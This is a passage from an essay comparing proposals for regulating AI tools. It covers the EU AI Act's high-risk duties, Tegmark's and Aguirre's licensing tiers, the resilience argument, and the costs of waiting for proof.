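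These duties are much the same for tools and agents. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager is high-risk, and so is one that rejects them by itself. In either case the provider must assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For many of the listed uses, the provider does the required assessment itself, while many medical devices need one from an outside body. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

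The Act addresses two dangers that accuracy tests alone would miss. It requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of automation bias. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training. A forecasting system that learned from bank runs it had helped cause would be an extreme case of this feedback loop.

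Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Existing laws on medical devices apply in the meantime, but an employer can keep using software to rank applicants without the new proof.

The high-risk list doesn't include the design of proteins or toxic molecules, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that enforcement against American companies is weak, and objects that the Act exempts military AI and doesn't treat the development of AGI as an unacceptable risk.

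### Permission for tools that meet a standard

In 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a "tool AI strategy", defining tool AI as AI that people can control. Governments would set national safety standards, and companies could develop any AI tools that met them. A system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the standards and be illegal to release. The company would have to provide the guarantee, as makers of aircraft and medicines already do.

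Some readers thought this definition was misleading because it could include an agent that acts independently, as long as people can control it. One said this reduced the proposal to little more than advice to build AI safely. Another objected that a general assistant that seemed harmless could write catastrophically dangerous code in response to a single request. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban a completely unrestricted assistant, but said they could still allow more limited ones.

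Tegmark recognised that a tool can be controllable and still do harm. Plastic explosives do nothing until someone sets them off, but governments still restrict who can have them and how they can be used. A similar rule could let licensed drug companies use a powerful toxicity predictor without letting everyone download it.

Aguirre proposes a more detailed scheme that sorts systems by their levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and requires more evidence as these properties combine.

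| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, with requirements for control, security, resistance to misuse and a permanent off-switch |
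| RT-4 | Above a set limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The limit for RT-4 is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, or 10²⁰ per second in use. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without much human oversight, even if its developer sells it as an adviser. A leading general model of late 2026 would probably belong in RT-3, because a simple scaffold can turn it into an agent.

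Aguirre would also make developers of RT-3 systems strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. Ordinary liability could apply instead if an approved safety case showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or small. This would give developers a financial reason to build more limited systems.

The tiers work badly for a narrow tool that can do great harm. A model that designs viruses may be expert at one task, with no autonomy or generality, which would put it in RT-1 beside AlphaFold. Limits on computing wouldn't restrict it either, since AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. But his list of exceptions to strict liability doesn't include this caveat, so such a system might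 escape strict liability by being narrow, passive and small.

An authority could fix this by naming dangerous subjects as well as general properties. The ratings from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are a starting point, since they depend on how much a tool could contribute to misuse. Someone would have to update such a list often and test tools that universities now release without review.

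In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a charity that supports work on new technologies, published a scenario, the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, and meant it as a plausible future for people to discuss. In it, developers concentrate on powerful, controllable systems with limited agency, which deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. A toxicity predictor is controllable and has no agency, so requiring control and limited agency would not by itself stop a licensed user from using one to look for poisons.

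Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a future of this kind, at least in the near term. In a comment on the launch post, one of its authors said people mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would leave society free to develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. A reader compared this with his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which only one of 39 votes was for banning AI agents. He thought the results might differ because his question implied a permanent ban.

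### The case for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on AI development. They regard AI as a tool that people can control without such measures or a technical breakthrough. Their main recommendation for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They also want governments to work to reduce uncertainty about what those risks are.

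The argument starts from the view that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its use. Testers can't foresee everything users will do. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to exchange more than a few messages with it. Organisations also have to learn how a system fits their own work, and much of what they need to know isn't written down.

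Narayanan and Kapoor support regulating particular uses of AI. They think rules like the FDA's already slow adoption where mistakes are serious, and that governments must write new rules as new dangerous uses appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, without requiring proof in advance that each trading program was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed to stop a superintelligence would make things much worse and probably add to problems such as inequality.

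The spread of Epic's sepsis tool fits poorly with this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool's failure to explain why safety concerns slow adoption, but more than half of American hospitals had deployed it. Existing rules and buyers' caution didn't slow its adoption enough for independent testing to come first.

New rules can also arrive late. Aguirre says that the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Its duties for high-risk uses will start more than three years after that. He adds that a widely used system is very hard to withdraw, so he would rather decide whether it is safe before anyone builds it.

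### What waiting costs

Proof takes time to gather, and people whom a good system could have helped may die waiting for it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new medical tool will save 500 lives a year and a 30% chance that it will cause 500 extra deaths a year. A two-year trial would show which is true. If hospitals wait for the trial and adopt the tool only if it works, they can expect to save 0.7 × 8 × 500 = 2,800 lives over ten years, since they would use it for at most eight of them.

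If they adopt it at once, the result depends on how quickly they would notice the harm and stop.

| Time needed to notice the harm | Expected lives saved over ten years without a trial |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,350 |
| 5 years | 2,750 |
| Never noticed | 2,000 |

Early adoption is better than the trial here if monitoring is good, but not if it is poor. The case for resilience is therefore strong where harm appears quickly and is easy to stop, as with a trading program that has a circuit breaker. It is weak where nobody records outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues found few trials, which suggests that outcomes in medicine often go unrecorded. The calculation also assumes that hospitals can stop the harm by giving up the tool, but that wouldn't stop a pathogen that has already spread.

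Aguirre accepts that a slower route to new cures is "a real cost", but argues in Keep The Future Human that almost everyone could still receive the benefits later, whereas a disaster could be permanent. This argument is stronger for AGI than for a cancer detector, because a faulty detector can't end civilisation and patients who die during its two-year trial receive no later benefit.

Large companies can also afford proof more easily than small ones. A trial that costs $5 million adds $5,000 per customer for a company that sells to 1,000 hospitals, but $250,000 for one that sells to 20. Licences could therefore leave a few companies in control of the most useful systems. Aguirre's tiers reduce this problem by placing no requirements on the weakest systems, and he also wants governments and charities to develop AI for the public. Publicly funded trials would help small companies too. Allowing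 anyone to download a model would spread control, but he objects that users can usually remove its safeguards.

Every rule also needs a definition of what it covers. A licence for "tools" gives companies a reason to call their agents tools, and a rule based on intended use gives them a reason to describe the use differently, as the maker of a blood-pressure wristband can. Aguirre's definition of autonomy doesn't rely on labels, but two experts could still disagree about whether someone could "easily" turn a particular model into an agent. Regulators would need a standard test, such as giving the model a published scaffold and measuring how long a task it can complete.

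### What each rule would catch

No single rule covers all the ways in which tools can do harm.

| Harm | FDA device review | EU high-risk duties | Aguirre's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical tool misses illness in new hospitals | In part | In part | If its risk calls for a safety case |
| Doctors accept its wrong advice | Only if the tests include doctors | In part, through duties on oversight | Only if the safety case covers its users |
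| Someone uses a design tool to make a poison | No | No | If its subject puts it in a higher tier |
| A buyer turns an adviser into an agent | Only for medical uses | Only for listed uses | Yes, if the change is easy |
| A forecast brings about what it predicts | Rarely | In part, for systems that keep learning | Only if the safety case covers it |

Rules based on use work well for ordinary errors, because a hospital regulator knows which mistakes injure patients, but attackers don't declare an intended purpose, so these rules are poor at catching misuse. Rules based on what a system can do are better at catching it, as long as they account for how dangerous the system's subject is. Neither kind of rule would have helped the man who asked GPT-N for a fusion reactor unless someone had thought to test whether its designs could be used as bombs.

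Some harms appear only after people have used a tool for a while. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their hospitals had introduced it than before. A trial that measured only doctors' performance with the AI on would have missed this decline. Any trial of practical size may also miss very rare side effects, as the 3/*n* rule shows. A bank forecaster can start a panic only after enough depositors read its forecasts.

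Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical devices in which clearance lapses unless the maker later provides confirming evidence. For example, ten hospitals could use a sepsis tool for a year, during which they would have to count missed cases and false alarms. The FDA would let the maker sell the tool everywhere if the results were good and end the clearance if they were bad or missing. The hospitals would also have to test doctors with the tool switched off to see whether their skills had faded. Ren and colleagues want a unified system for monitoring devices, which would make such evidence easier to collect.

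Temporary permission works only if the authority can take it back. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alarm, but the developer of a virus-design model can't retrieve downloaded copies. For tools that can't be recalled, a regulator has to see the evidence before release.
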